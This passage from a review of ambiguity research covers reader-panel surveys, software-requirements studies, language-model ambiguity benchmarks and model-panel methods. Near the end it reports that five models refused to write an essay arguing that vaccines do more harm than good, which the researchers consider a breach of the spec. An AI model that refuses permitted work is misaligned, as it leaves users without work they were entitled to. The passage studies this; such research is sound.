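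A panel should generally resemble the people or AI agents that will act on the text. If many users of a specification are non-native speakers, a panel that leaves them out will underestimate the risk of misreading. Including many non-native speakers when few users are could exaggerate that risk. When a document has several groups of readers, researchers should also report the answers for each group. If ten developers all choose one reading and three customers all choose the other, the combined result is a 77% majority, which hides the complete disagreement between the two groups.

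### Practitioners disagree about "if"

Experienced readers can disagree even about ordinary sentences. Fischbach and colleagues tested this with requirements that make one event depend on another, such as "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown". This may mean only that an error is *sufficient* for the message, which leaves open what happens when there is no error. Or it may mean that an error is also *necessary*, so the system must not show the message without one.

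The 104 practitioners who completed the survey worked in 22 industries, and about 31% had more than ten years' experience. Each judged 12 conditional sentences. Four described an automatic car door, four came from aerospace documents, and four were abstract sentences about "event A" and "event B". Each set of four had one sentence with "if", "when", "while" and "after" respectively. For each sentence, they said what would happen if the first event did not occur, and when the second event would occur if the first one did.

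They divided almost evenly on the first question. Of the 1,248 answers, 46.9% treated the first event as necessary and 51% said that the sentence didn't define what would happen without it. More experienced people were no more likely to choose one answer than the other. Familiarity with the domain changed the split slightly but didn't produce agreement. For the car-door sentence, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary, while a small majority for the aerospace and abstract sentences treated it as only sufficient.

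People mostly took "while" to mean that the two events happen together, but they disagreed about "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 people thought the events were simultaneous, 43 thought the second followed immediately, and 19 thought it could follow at any later point.

These answers would do badly on the threshold test. With both questions counted together, no interpretation of any sentence got more than 56 of the 104 votes (54%). On timing alone, only one sentence would pass at τ = 0.8. It used "while", and 84 people (80.8%) gave the same answer. A sentence with "after" got 83 matching answers (79.8%) and would fail by one vote.

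Fischbach and colleagues found most of their participants through personal contacts, and 94.2% were non-native speakers of English, mainly working in Germany. They point out that non-native readers are normal on many projects, but the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The survey also asked directly about a case the sentences left unstated, which readers might not otherwise have considered. The disagreement may not always lead to different software, since hardly any developer would show an error message when nothing had gone wrong, whichever answer they gave. It matters more for testing, because someone who thinks the condition is only sufficient may not write a test for what happens when it is not met. Fischbach and colleagues recommend that writers state explicitly what happens in that case.

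### Does disagreement predict damage?

If disagreement is a good proxy for harm, a project whose requirements readers interpret differently should have trouble because of those differences. The project that de Bruijn and Dekkers studied looked like an example. A contractor spent over 40,000 hours on a data-processing system that was supposed to take 10,000. The project ended in May 2009, after independent testers found more than 100 blocking issues, and the contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

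De Bruijn and Dekkers gave 102 of the 279 requirements to their three reviewers, who were new to the project but had domain knowledge similar to the development team's. The reviewers interpreted 36 requirements the same way, 41 in two ways and 25 in three ways, so they disagreed about 66, or 65%.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for the causes of 40 of the 109 most serious issues that concerned the requirements. They included five that looked likely to involve ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random. They blamed an issue on ambiguity only if the software satisfied the requirement, the testers had rejected it because of a different but valid interpretation, the testers had respected the contractor's freedom to choose a design, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

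Only one issue met all four conditions. The requirement was for batch processing to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never learned what counted as reasonable. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the overrun. For 27 of the other issues, the contractor accepted that the software was behaving wrongly.

This is striking, but it doesn't directly test whether disagreement predicts damage. A direct test would compare the number of defects arising from the 66 disputed requirements with the number from the 36 agreed ones, which de Bruijn and Dekkers don't report. The project also dealt with much of the ambiguity before it could cause defects. The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops with the customer, for which the budget allowed 180 hours. The records don't show how much of the overrun came from further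 clarification, which would be a harm from ambiguity even if it caused no defects.

The figures also don't show that checking for disagreement would have wasted money. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five of the disputed requirements in about half a day, and the panel then agreed on four of them. At the same pace, having the panel read all 279 requirements would take about 25 person-days, and rewriting the 180 or so that it disputed would take about 18 days. Together that is roughly 340 hours, less than the 550 spent on the one issue. But this estimate assumes that one person rewrote the five requirements, and it leaves out the time needed to check the new wording with the customer. The contractor also couldn't have learned from better wording alone how fast the batch processing had to be.

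A second study, by Philippo, looked at a successful project with 205 requirements. Ribeiro (2016) reports in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* that Philippo traced three of 100 sampled defects to ambiguity and estimated that all three were cheap to repair.

Ribeiro objects that both studies relied on random samples, which can easily miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. In the study by de Bruijn and Dekkers, the researchers read through all 109 issues, but an issue outside the five suspicious ones had only about a one-in-three chance of being examined closely. Ribeiro therefore searched three complete specifications, totaling 277 pages, for "persistent" ambiguities, the kinds people tend not to notice and so never discuss. Examples are a misplaced "only", an unclear "this", and plurals that could refer to a group or to each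 of its members.

*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) presents the work as a serious attempt to refute the two earlier studies, which it failed to do. Taking the surrounding text into account, Ribeiro found 18 ambiguities. He ranked them by how much damage they might cause and asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the one or two ranked highest, four in total. The engineers hadn't noticed any of the four, but said that their teams had all understood the text the same way and that no damage had resulted.

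Ribeiro and Berry conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved interpret the ambiguities the same way. Four cases are too few to support such a general claim. If half of all such ambiguities were harmful, four chosen at random would all be harmless one time in 16. These four were the ones that seemed most dangerous, which makes the result somewhat stronger. But all three projects came from one company with a thorough process. The evidence that the teams agreed comes from their chief engineers' memories, and nobody asked the team members separately.

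Those who think ambiguity is costly can also reply that discussion doesn't help with a disagreement nobody has noticed. Kamsties and colleagues point out that two teams building components that have to work together may interpret a shared requirement differently. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a specification with a good reputation could be more dangerous than the bad one they studied, because developers would be less likely to question it. Ribeiro cites an estimate that a defect costs at least 14 times as much to fix in testing as in the requirements phase, and still recommends looking for persistent ambiguities in systems such as nuclear power plants, where a single mistake could kill people.

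*Investigating the Impact of SRS Quality on Project Success* (2009) covers roughly 40 projects and reports that those whose specifications fell below a certain quality were at high risk of failure. But it measured overall quality, so it can't show how much of the risk came from ambiguity.

On present evidence, disagreement among outside readers is a weak guide to whether ambiguity will damage a project whose developers can question the customer and each other. These studies provide much less evidence about documents whose readers have to act on them without asking anyone.

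### Harmless disagreement and unanimous mistakes

Even a large panel with well-chosen members has two limitations. The first is that readers may interpret a sentence differently but still build the same thing. De Bruijn and Dekkers give the example of a requirement that users be able to change the start and end dates of a process. The three reviewers were convinced that they understood it differently, and their notes did differ on whether one date could change without the other. But de Bruijn and Dekkers found it hard to believe that the reviewers would have built truly different solutions. Yang and colleagues handled a simpler version of this problem by merging two phrases that referred to the same parameters. That isn't enough here, because someone has to work out how each reading would affect the finished system.

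Customers sometimes leave a choice open on purpose. One requirement in the failed project was that users be able to control the application by keyboard, without specifying the keys. Reviewers who imagined different shortcuts would not have found a fault, since the contractor was free to choose. *On the role of ambiguity in RE* (2010) argues more generally that it is too simple to treat ambiguity as merely a defect to avoid at all costs.

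The other, more dangerous blind spot is that all the readers may agree on a reading the writer didn't intend. With the water tank requirement, asking more software engineers with the same training wouldn't have helped. The binomial calculation treats readers' errors as independent, but people who share a background can share an assumption. When they do, 1,300 of them are no more likely to expose it than 13.

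Readers can also agree on an interpretation that is too coarse to be useful. De Bruijn and Dekkers' reviewers all understood "overview of old and new values with difference percentages" as the difference between the old and new values expressed as a percentage. That interpretation leaves open which value the percentage is based on. If the old value is 80 and the new one is 100, the difference is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one, so the reviewers could have agreed on the sentence and still written programs that displayed different numbers.

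A worked example can reveal this kind of difference, because each reader has to say what the system should display for 80 and 100. Somebody also has to compare their answers with the writer's to find out whether they have all misunderstood. For the water tank, the example would have needed to include waves, which the engineers hadn't thought of, so someone who knew how the tank behaved would have had to supply it.

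## What do ambiguity benchmarks ask of language models?

For most language-model ambiguity benchmarks, researchers decide in advance which texts are ambiguous and which readings each one allows, rather than polling readers about what the texts mean. They then score a model by how closely its answers match these labels. The model usually has to detect ambiguity or list the possible readings, whereas Chantree and Yang mainly asked people which reading they had chosen. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with the labels, and how much that matters depends on how the researchers made them.

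### Finding ambiguity through its consequences

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* presents AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 pairs of English sentences. The benchmark isn't meant to list every meaning a sentence could have, since the number can be very large. In one collection of parsed text, 5% of the sentences had at least 650,000 possible analyses each.

Instead they used natural language inference, a standard task in which someone decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). A pair counts as ambiguous only if plausible readings of either sentence lead to different answers. For example, "John and Anna are not a couple" contradicts "John and Anna are married" if they are married to each other, but the answer is neutral if each is married to someone else.

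The researchers wrote or collected 142 of the pairs, some of them from linguistics textbooks. To get the rest, they took pairs that two annotators had disagreed on in an older dataset, grouped each with four similar pairs, and had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write more of the same kind. They kept a new pair if a classifier gave at least a 5% probability to more than one answer. Two linguistics students from a group of 37 then annotated each pair separately, marking every answer they thought possible and rewriting the ambiguous sentence once for each reading. One of the researchers merged the two sets of annotations and could add readings that both students had missed. The students annotated 2,616 pairs, and 1,503 were kept. About 35% of the finished benchmark is ambiguous.

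The researchers sorted 100 of the ambiguous pairs by type. About 45% were pragmatic, such as "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can express either a worry or bad news. Only 9% were syntactic and 3% were about what an expression refers to, so a score on AmbiEnt is a poor measure of how well a model handles the ambiguous coordinations and pronouns that Chantree and Yang studied.

For the enumeration test, the researchers told each model that the sentence was ambiguous, so it didn't have to notice the ambiguity itself. They showed it four solved examples and asked for the readings. Three crowdworkers then judged its output on 50 pairs. The model passed a pair if a majority accepted all its readings and agreed with the answer it had attached to each. GPT-4, the best of the six models, passed 32% of the pairs. The benchmark's own readings passed about 90% by a similar standard.

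The grading was generous for some of the answers that passed. For example, in "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", following his dreams may be either what he does or what his mother advises. ChatGPT produced one version ending "and therefore does follow his dreams" and another ending "and therefore does not follow his dreams". Both are technically valid, but they don't show which words caused the ambiguity.

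GPT-4 also contradicted itself on a true-or-false test about ambiguous sentences, each with two correct readings. For 76% of these pairs of readings, it marked as true that the sentence might mean either one, but also that the sentence could mean only the first and that it could mean only the second.

The ranking of the models depended on the test. Flan-T5, a small Google model, passed none of the pairs in the enumeration test, but came first among the four models in a test of whether a model predicts text that fits either reading. In a detection test that mixed clear and ambiguous pairs, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the full set of possible answers, and the best one got the set exactly right 43.6% of the time.

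These results are from 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Trick or Neat* reports newer AmbiEnt scores, but only for four small open models with about seven billion parameters each. When asked whether the text was ambiguous, these models were right about 70%, 69%, 64% and 30% of the time. If the test kept AmbiEnt's original proportion of ambiguous examples, a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 65%. Neither set of results is a good guide to the strongest models of 2026.

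### Do readers disagree because the text is ambiguous?

Unlike most benchmarks, AmbiEnt also includes a study of how ordinary readers divide on its ambiguous pairs. Nine crowdworkers first chose a single answer for each original pair. They then saw the possible readings of the ambiguous sentence, said which were plausible, and answered again with each reading in place of the original sentence.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.12 for the original pairs and 0.67 for the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from the wording, because rewriting the sentences would not have helped so much if the crowdworkers had been careless or had held different views about what "follows from" means.

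It also suggests that many of the pairs the linguists called ambiguous do divide readers. The paper gives the votes for seven examples. In the John and Anna example, five of the nine crowdworkers chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". The cat example split them seven to two. All seven examples would be nocuous at a threshold of 0.8, and five of them at 0.7.

But a kappa of 0.12 describes the whole set, so it doesn't show how many individual pairs would pass or fail. The set also probably contains more divisive pairs than ordinary text would, because most of it was built from examples that earlier annotators had disagreed about. In addition, the crowdworkers voted for answers rather than readings. In one pair, a statement made in March is that a couple plan to marry "next December", and the question is whether they plan to marry next year. The answer is definite under either reading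 of "next December", yet two of the nine crowdworkers chose "neutral". They may have noticed both readings and been unable to decide between them, but the survey gave them no way to report this.

The second step shows that accepting a reading is much easier than thinking of one. On average, 93.7% of the crowdworkers accepted all the correct readings of a sentence when they saw them written out. They were also lenient, accepting 46.7% of the distractors mixed in with the correct readings. The distractors were made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back, and some were probably faithful paraphrases. Asking people whether a reading is possible will therefore turn up many more ambiguities than asking them what a sentence means.

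### Models that flag almost everything

In later detection tests, models' most common error was flagging clear text as ambiguous. Orchid, the coding benchmark in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, pairs each ambiguous requirement with the clear one it was made from. A model that flagged everything would therefore have a precision of 50%, and most of the models' precision scores were close to that.

The published precision and recall imply how often each model flagged the clear originals as ambiguous. In the part of Orchid based on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the requirements with an ambiguous word and about 94% of the clear originals. GPT-4 flagged 79% and 64%. In another part, based on BigCodeBench, GPT-4 flagged about 88% of the clear originals but only 79% of the requirements with an ambiguous word, so a requirement it flagged was less likely to be ambiguous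 than one it didn't.

*Trick or Neat* found a similar "yes bias". Its dataset, AmbAdv, has 1,529 sentences made from 40 ambiguous ones by changing the word order or replacing a word. Google's Gemma answered "yes" to nearly everything. By the dataset's labels, always answering "yes" would be correct about 51% of the time on the sentences with ambiguous grammar and 27% on the rest. Gemma scored 52.5% on the first group, and 26.8% and 24.7% on the two kinds of sentence in the second.

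*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and their unambiguous rewrites. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly classified 65.6% as ambiguous or unambiguous. The reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous. A much smaller language model that Wu and colleagues trained on part of the dataset classified 94.7% correctly. It may have learned what the annotators meant by ambiguity, but it may also have learned to recognize signs of their rewriting, such as extra words added for clarity.

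Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had 12 models classify 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%, and only two models beat the 58% they would have scored by always answering "unambiguous". When asked which of two sentences was more ambiguous, the models were right 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

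Requiring a one-word answer may be part of the problem. Mo and colleagues found that many models strongly favoured one answer regardless of the sentence, and that their answers were usually more balanced when they reasoned first. The researchers conclude that testing a model with yes-or-no questions can underestimate its ability.

*Trick or Neat* offers some support for this. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations as the models processed 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope". Some probes separated the ambiguous variants from the clear ones with over 90% accuracy, better than the models' own answers. But the variants differ mainly in their last noun, and the ambiguous ones end in words like "telescope" and "binoculars", so a probe could do well by recognising optical instruments, without any general representation of ambiguity.

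Labelled examples can help models detect ambiguity much better. When Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 similar sentences with their labels, its score rose from 62.6 to 87.0 on a measure that weights the ambiguous and clear classes equally. In *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found the same effect on requirements from industry. Across three datasets, models classified ambiguous requirements 20.2% better on average with ten relevant examples than with none.

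The examples may have made the models more sensitive to ambiguity, or may only have shown them what these annotators counted as ambiguous. Learning the annotators' standard would still be useful within a company. Unterbusch and Vogelsang (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration*, argue that what counts as a defect in a requirement varies with the project, the domain and the people interpreting it, so a tool has to learn local standards.

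The abstract of the industrial study doesn't specify how the labels were made, so it's unclear whether the 20.2% gain means that a tool finds more nocuous ambiguity. If engineers marked requirements that looked ambiguous to them, the models learned to imitate that judgment. If the engineers wrote down their interpretations separately and compared them, the models learned something closer to what Yang's classifier learned. Eight industry experts rated the models' output, including the explanations, at 3.84 out of 5 on average for naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance, but experts can find an explanation of a possible misreading convincing even if nobody would misread the requirement that way.

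### Finding the second reading

Models did worse still when they had to list the readings. Wu and colleagues asked models what each Chinese sentence meant and compared the answers with the annotators' lists. DeepSeek-R1 found 39.7% of the listed meanings, and no model matched a list exactly. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that the sentence was ambiguous raised that figure only to 40.3%.

Wu and colleagues say that models tend to "overthink" and propose far-fetched meanings, but their scores point more to missed ones. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of listed meanings that a model finds with the share of its own meanings that are right. For DeepSeek-R1 this was 55.5%. Given how few meanings it found, it could not have scored above about 56.8% even if everything it proposed had been correct. So nearly all its meanings matched the list, and it usually stopped too early. (A reasoning model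 did the matching, so the scores also depend on that model's judgment.)

The Orchid results show the same gap between flagging ambiguity and explaining it. On the BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the requirements with ambiguous grammar but gave plausible interpretations or clarification options for only 17%. Without that explanation, the writer still has to find the ambiguity.

Models can fail these benchmarks even when they find all the readings. Mo and colleagues give the example of a Chinese phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". Alibaba's Qwen3-32B identified both meanings, rated the first more natural, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous. Mo and colleagues count this as an error, which they call "premature ambiguity resolution". But if nearly all readers would also choose the first meaning, the phrase is innocuous,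 and the model's answer is the one a requirements engineer would want. Deciding whether the answer is an error requires asking readers, which Mo and colleagues didn't do.

### Who decided that the sentence was ambiguous?

The table lists the sources of the labels, with the pronoun surveys from requirements engineering for comparison.

| Source | What makes an item ambiguous | Human check |
|---|---|---|
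| *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* | Linguistics students or the researchers find readings that change the answer | A researcher merges the students' annotations; nine crowdworkers per item review ambiguous pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | Native speakers write or collect a sentence and list its meanings | The annotators assess quality |
| Mo and colleagues | The sentence fits one of 18 grammatical templates and meets its conditions | Two annotators review the items that a model called ambiguous |
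| *Trick or Neat* | The researchers replace or reorder words in an ambiguous sentence | Three annotators label half the items |
| *Clarity Is Not Assumed* | A model edits a clear requirement to make it ambiguous | Experts check 1,312 of the 5,216 edited requirements |
| Yang and colleagues | Readers choose different antecedents for a pronoun | At least 13 readers judge each pronoun |

Only the last row's labels come from readers who interpreted the text differently. The labels in the other rows rest on a judgment that a second reading is possible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy scores measure agreement with the annotators and that they don't claim an objective standard for ambiguity.

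A survey of readers would probably not support some of the annotators' labels. In one sentence from the Chinese benchmark, a nurse asks a patient, "Can you close the window?" The annotators label it as ambiguous between a question about the patient's ability and a polite request. Both readings are possible, but few patients would take it as only a question about their ability.

A template has the same weakness. Its conditions can rule out some nonsensical readings, but they don't show how strongly readers prefer one of the remaining readings. One Chinese sentence that Mo and colleagues classify as ambiguous can mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. They had eight versions of Qwen translate it 50 times each. In 92% to 100% of each version's translations, the weak were protected, and in none were they clearly the protectors. Mo and colleagues conclude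 that a dominant interpretation makes a sentence seem less ambiguous. People may read the sentence differently from models, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to divide evenly on it.

Orchid defines ambiguity strictly, but edits are less reliable than they look. A requirement counts as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations produce programs that give different outputs for at least one input. This excludes the differences in wording that caused trouble in Yang's survey. One edited requirement asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program could return either [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and programmers could easily disagree about which is correct.

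However, someone still has to decide which interpretations are plausible. Another of Orchid's requirements is "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits". The original task was to multiply only the odd digits, and the edit removed the word "odd". The benchmark therefore lists two interpretations, which give 15 and 180 for 3526. Hardly any reader of the edited version would think of the odd digits, so the incomplete requirement would mislead everyone in the same way without making them disagree. Orchid's tests come from the original tasks, so a program that multiplies all the digits fails. On average, the edits lowered the share of programs that passed by 7.2 percentage points, and failures of this kind contribute to that figure. The researchers also compared the programs that models wrote for the same requirement, which comes closer to comparing readings.

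Text labeled clear can also be ambiguous. Orchid didn't poll readers about its "clear" originals, so some of the models' false alarms may have been justified. AmbiEnt used a classifier to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. The classifier flagged 88.8% of the claims whose ambiguity a fact-checker had mentioned, but those made up only 12.4% of the claims it flagged. When the researchers inspected the rest, they found many real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. One claim was that Donald Trump said "on his very first day in office" he would require schools to allow guns. The quoted phrase could date either the statement or the requirement.

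Annotators are particularly likely to miss unacknowledged ambiguity. For example, many would probably see no ambiguity in the "if" sentences from Fischbach and colleagues' survey, although practitioners disagreed about what those sentences meant.

### A perfect score with 30% precision

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. Suppose a document has 100 sentences with two possible readings each. In a survey, readers disagree about 30 of them and agree about the other 70. Model A flags all 100 sentences, while Model B flags 40, including 27 of the 30 that readers disagree about.

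| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision for detecting ambiguity | 100% | 100% |
| Recall for detecting ambiguity | 100% | 40% |
| Precision for nocuous ambiguity | 30% | 67.5% |
| Recall for nocuous ambiguity | 100% | 90% |

On a detection benchmark, Model A gets a perfect score and Model B misses more than half of the ambiguities. But for someone revising the document, Model A is no more useful than a list of every sentence, and 70 of its 100 warnings are unnecessary. Model B spares the writer from checking 60 sentences but misses three that matter. On a safety-critical project, those three could be reason enough to prefer Model A, but the benchmark score is no help in making that choice because it doesn't distinguish the 30 sentences that matter from the other 70.

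Now suppose the document also has 100 sentences that the annotators called clear, but ten of these divide readers and no one has noticed. Model A keeps its perfect score only if it leaves all ten unflagged. It then finds 30 of the 40 nocuous sentences, and a model that correctly flagged the other ten would lose points for it.

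## How is disagreement among language models measured?

A model can also serve as a reader without judging whether a text is ambiguous. Researchers can collect several model readings and compare them, as Kamsties and colleagues recommended doing with stakeholders' readings, but at much lower cost. A *model panel* is a set of models, prompts or repeated runs whose readings of one text a researcher compares.

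### What varies in a panel

The simplest panel is one model run several times. A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely ones. If the runs produce two readings, the model gives some weight to both. If they all agree, a second reading may still be possible but not have come up. If a model chooses a second reading 20% of the time, five runs will all miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and 20 runs will all miss it about 1% of the time. More runs make a miss less likely, but they still only show how one model reads the text.

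A researcher can instead vary the prompt, for example by telling the model to interpret a rule narrowly or to write its answer in a different notation. This can produce readings that are rare in ordinary runs. However, because the researcher picks the prompts, the share of prompts that lead to a reading does not indicate what share of people would choose it. A model told to read narrowly may also produce a reading that nobody would adopt unprompted.

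Using different models comes closest to asking different people, since companies train their models differently. But the models may disagree only because a weaker one made a mistake, and they may agree because their training overlaps.

Measuring disagreement requires someone to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues had this problem with the CCSDS parameters. One solution is to have the models write something a computer can compare.

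### Comparing formulas

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, measured disagreement on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement into logic five times at a high temperature. Every translation used the same list of 85 variables, such as flow rates and alarm states. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then compared each pair of translations. It searched for a state of the machine that one translation allows and the other forbids. If it found none, the two translations were equivalent.

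Two of the requirements set the volume limit for detecting air in the line. The limit is 0.2 mL if the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL if it is in the range of 200 to 400. The ranges overlap at 200. The first requirement could therefore become either of these formulas:

- A: if 0 ≤ flow ≤ 200, then limit = 0.2
- B: if 0 ≤ flow < 200, then limit = 0.2

A flow of exactly 200 with a limit of 0.3 satisfies B, which has no condition for that flow, but violates A. A search for a state that satisfies A but violates B finds nothing, because B allows everything that A allows. The first state is enough to show that the formulas differ, and the engineer can then clarify which limit applies at a flow of 200.

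The overlap matters because if both ranges include a flow of 200, the machine needs two different limits at that flow. Hall and Eiers also ran a general check for contradictions, but it tests only whether some state satisfies all the requirements. The requirements could pass that check because they can all be met at a flow of 100, even if no limit could satisfy both at 200.

The comparison flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (about 19%). The solver's examples then went back to the model, which rewrote the requirements until its five translations agreed. None of the 64 was still flagged at the end. In the new wording, the lower range runs up to and includes 200, and the upper range starts above it. (The count of 12 deserves some caution, since the paper lists 14 different translations of one requirement, which five runs can't produce.)

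Agreement after rewriting doesn't mean the new text is right. One original requirement had a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version has "at exactly the set rate", and the translations agree because the volume option is gone. If clinicians need to set a volume, the new requirement is wrong, even though it is clear. Hall and Eiers leave the final review to the user, who would have to notice the missing option.

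Some flags may also come from the translation rather than the English. To resolve one flag, the model changed "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode", a difference few engineers would notice. The model may have been choosing between two variables related to bypass.

### Comparing programs

In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement by comparing programs. Their tool, SpecFix, has a model write 20 programs for the same requirement, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. Each group counts as one reading, and the entropy of the groups measures how much the model's readings vary. An earlier tool, ClarifyGPT, classifies a requirement as ambiguous unless all the programs give the same outputs.

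One requirement was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 10% of its programs, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels. In the other 90%, it swapped the case of only the consonants. The entropy of this split is about 0.47 bits, so the requirement would count as innocuous at a threshold of 0.8, even though a worked example in the requirement shows that the 10% were right.

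Another requirement was to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or all but one. All 20 programs kept one, so the entropy was zero, but the example in the requirement showed that every copy should be deleted. SpecFix detected the mistake only because it also checks whether the programs reproduce the examples.

Jia and colleagues measured how much each check contributed, using GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Rewriting the requirements only to reduce entropy, which makes the model more consistent, raised the share of correct programs by 0.9%. Rewriting them only to fit the examples, which show what the requirements' author wanted, raised it by 4.2%. Doing both raised it by 6.8%.

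Comparing programs worked better than asking the model about ambiguity. When GPT-4o was asked to find and resolve ambiguities in the MBPP+ problems, it rewrote 83% of the requirements, and the share of correct programs fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. SpecFix, which compares programs, rewrote 32% and raised the share to 80.6%. Requirements rewritten with one model also helped other models by 9.6% on average, so the flaws in the original requirements weren't all specific to one model.

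Tests can miss a difference that appears only on an untested input. A solver covers every state its variables can describe. However, Hall and Eiers' formulas describe a single moment, so they can only approximate a requirement that a pump stop and stay stopped.

### Two notations, two near-unanimous answers

The notation a model writes in can also change how it interprets a task. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) build two small formal languages for each programming task from fragments of the model's earlier attempts. The languages break the problem up differently, so the model can't write a formula in the second just by renaming the terms of its formula in the first.

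One of Dai and colleagues' tasks, HumanEval/154, is to check whether a word or any rotation of it appears inside another word. The instructions leave out the case where the word to look for is empty. Dai and colleagues first had Qwen3.6-Flash, an Alibaba model, translate the task into ordinary logic 30 times. Of the 22 valid translations, 13 formed a single group that required the answer "true" for an empty word, as the official solution does. Two formed a group that required "false", and the other seven all differed from one another.

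In the first special language, eight of ten translations belonged to the "false" group, while in the second, all ten belonged to the "true" group. Across both languages, the most common reading accounted for only about half of the translations. A researcher who used only one of the languages would have seen strong agreement and had little reason to suspect an ambiguity.

Dai and colleagues found this case while inspecting their results by hand, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. They also measured how often two wrong translations were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, this happened in 25.2% of pairs written in ordinary logic and 21.9% of pairs with one translation in each special language. On a harder set of problems, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. Changing the notation therefore removes some shared mistakes, but most remain.

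### Simulated novices and experts

Readers also differ in what they know. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* tries to imitate these differences with three collections of Wikipedia articles. For a specification of a road-weather system, the "novice" collection had 99 pages, the "intermediate" one 5,385 and the "expert" one 31,774.

A model first picks out terms that might be ambiguous and writes a question about each, such as how often a "regular" report should appear. If the specification doesn't answer the question, the program retrieves the three most relevant passages from each of three collections. It then looks for three passages, one from each collection, that are all similar to one another. If it finds them, it treats the requirement as clear. Otherwise, it flags the requirement.

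This method compares passages rather than readings. Wikipedia articles about a term can differ even when everyone would understand the requirement the same way, and they can be similar without clarifying the requirement. The program missed an ambiguity about "data submission errors" because the articles were similar in this way. Adding more articles also doesn't give the program expertise. In a specification for a system that processes vehicle data, one suggested rewrite defined "measures of effectiveness" by the amount of daylight in a room.

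### Testing the rules for AI systems

A panel can also test the rules that developers write in ordinary language for their models to follow. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs.

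Zhang and colleagues had twelve models from four companies answer the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. The disagreement score for a request was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. Zhang and colleagues also calculated it for smaller groups, including five OpenAI models, and treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

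Three models then judged whether the five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for their behaviour. By majority vote, the judges found that all five had failed to follow it on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by the amount of disagreement, this rate rose from 0.7% for requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% for those with the most.

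They argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably defective, since a clear rule should allow at least one of them. This is plausible, and they found examples where the rules did conflict. But a difficult request could make models both disagree and break clear rules. In about 95% of the high-disagreement sample, at least one model complied, so disagreement is better for choosing which rules to inspect than for showing that a rule is defective.

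Agreement among models could also hide problems. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think these refusals break the spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, but a search for disagreement would have missed them.

The three judges are more like a panel of readers, because they applied the same spec to the same answers. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In one case, they disagreed about an answer that outlined a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science conflicted with the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. An editor could resolve this disagreement by adding a sentence about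 omissions to the spec.

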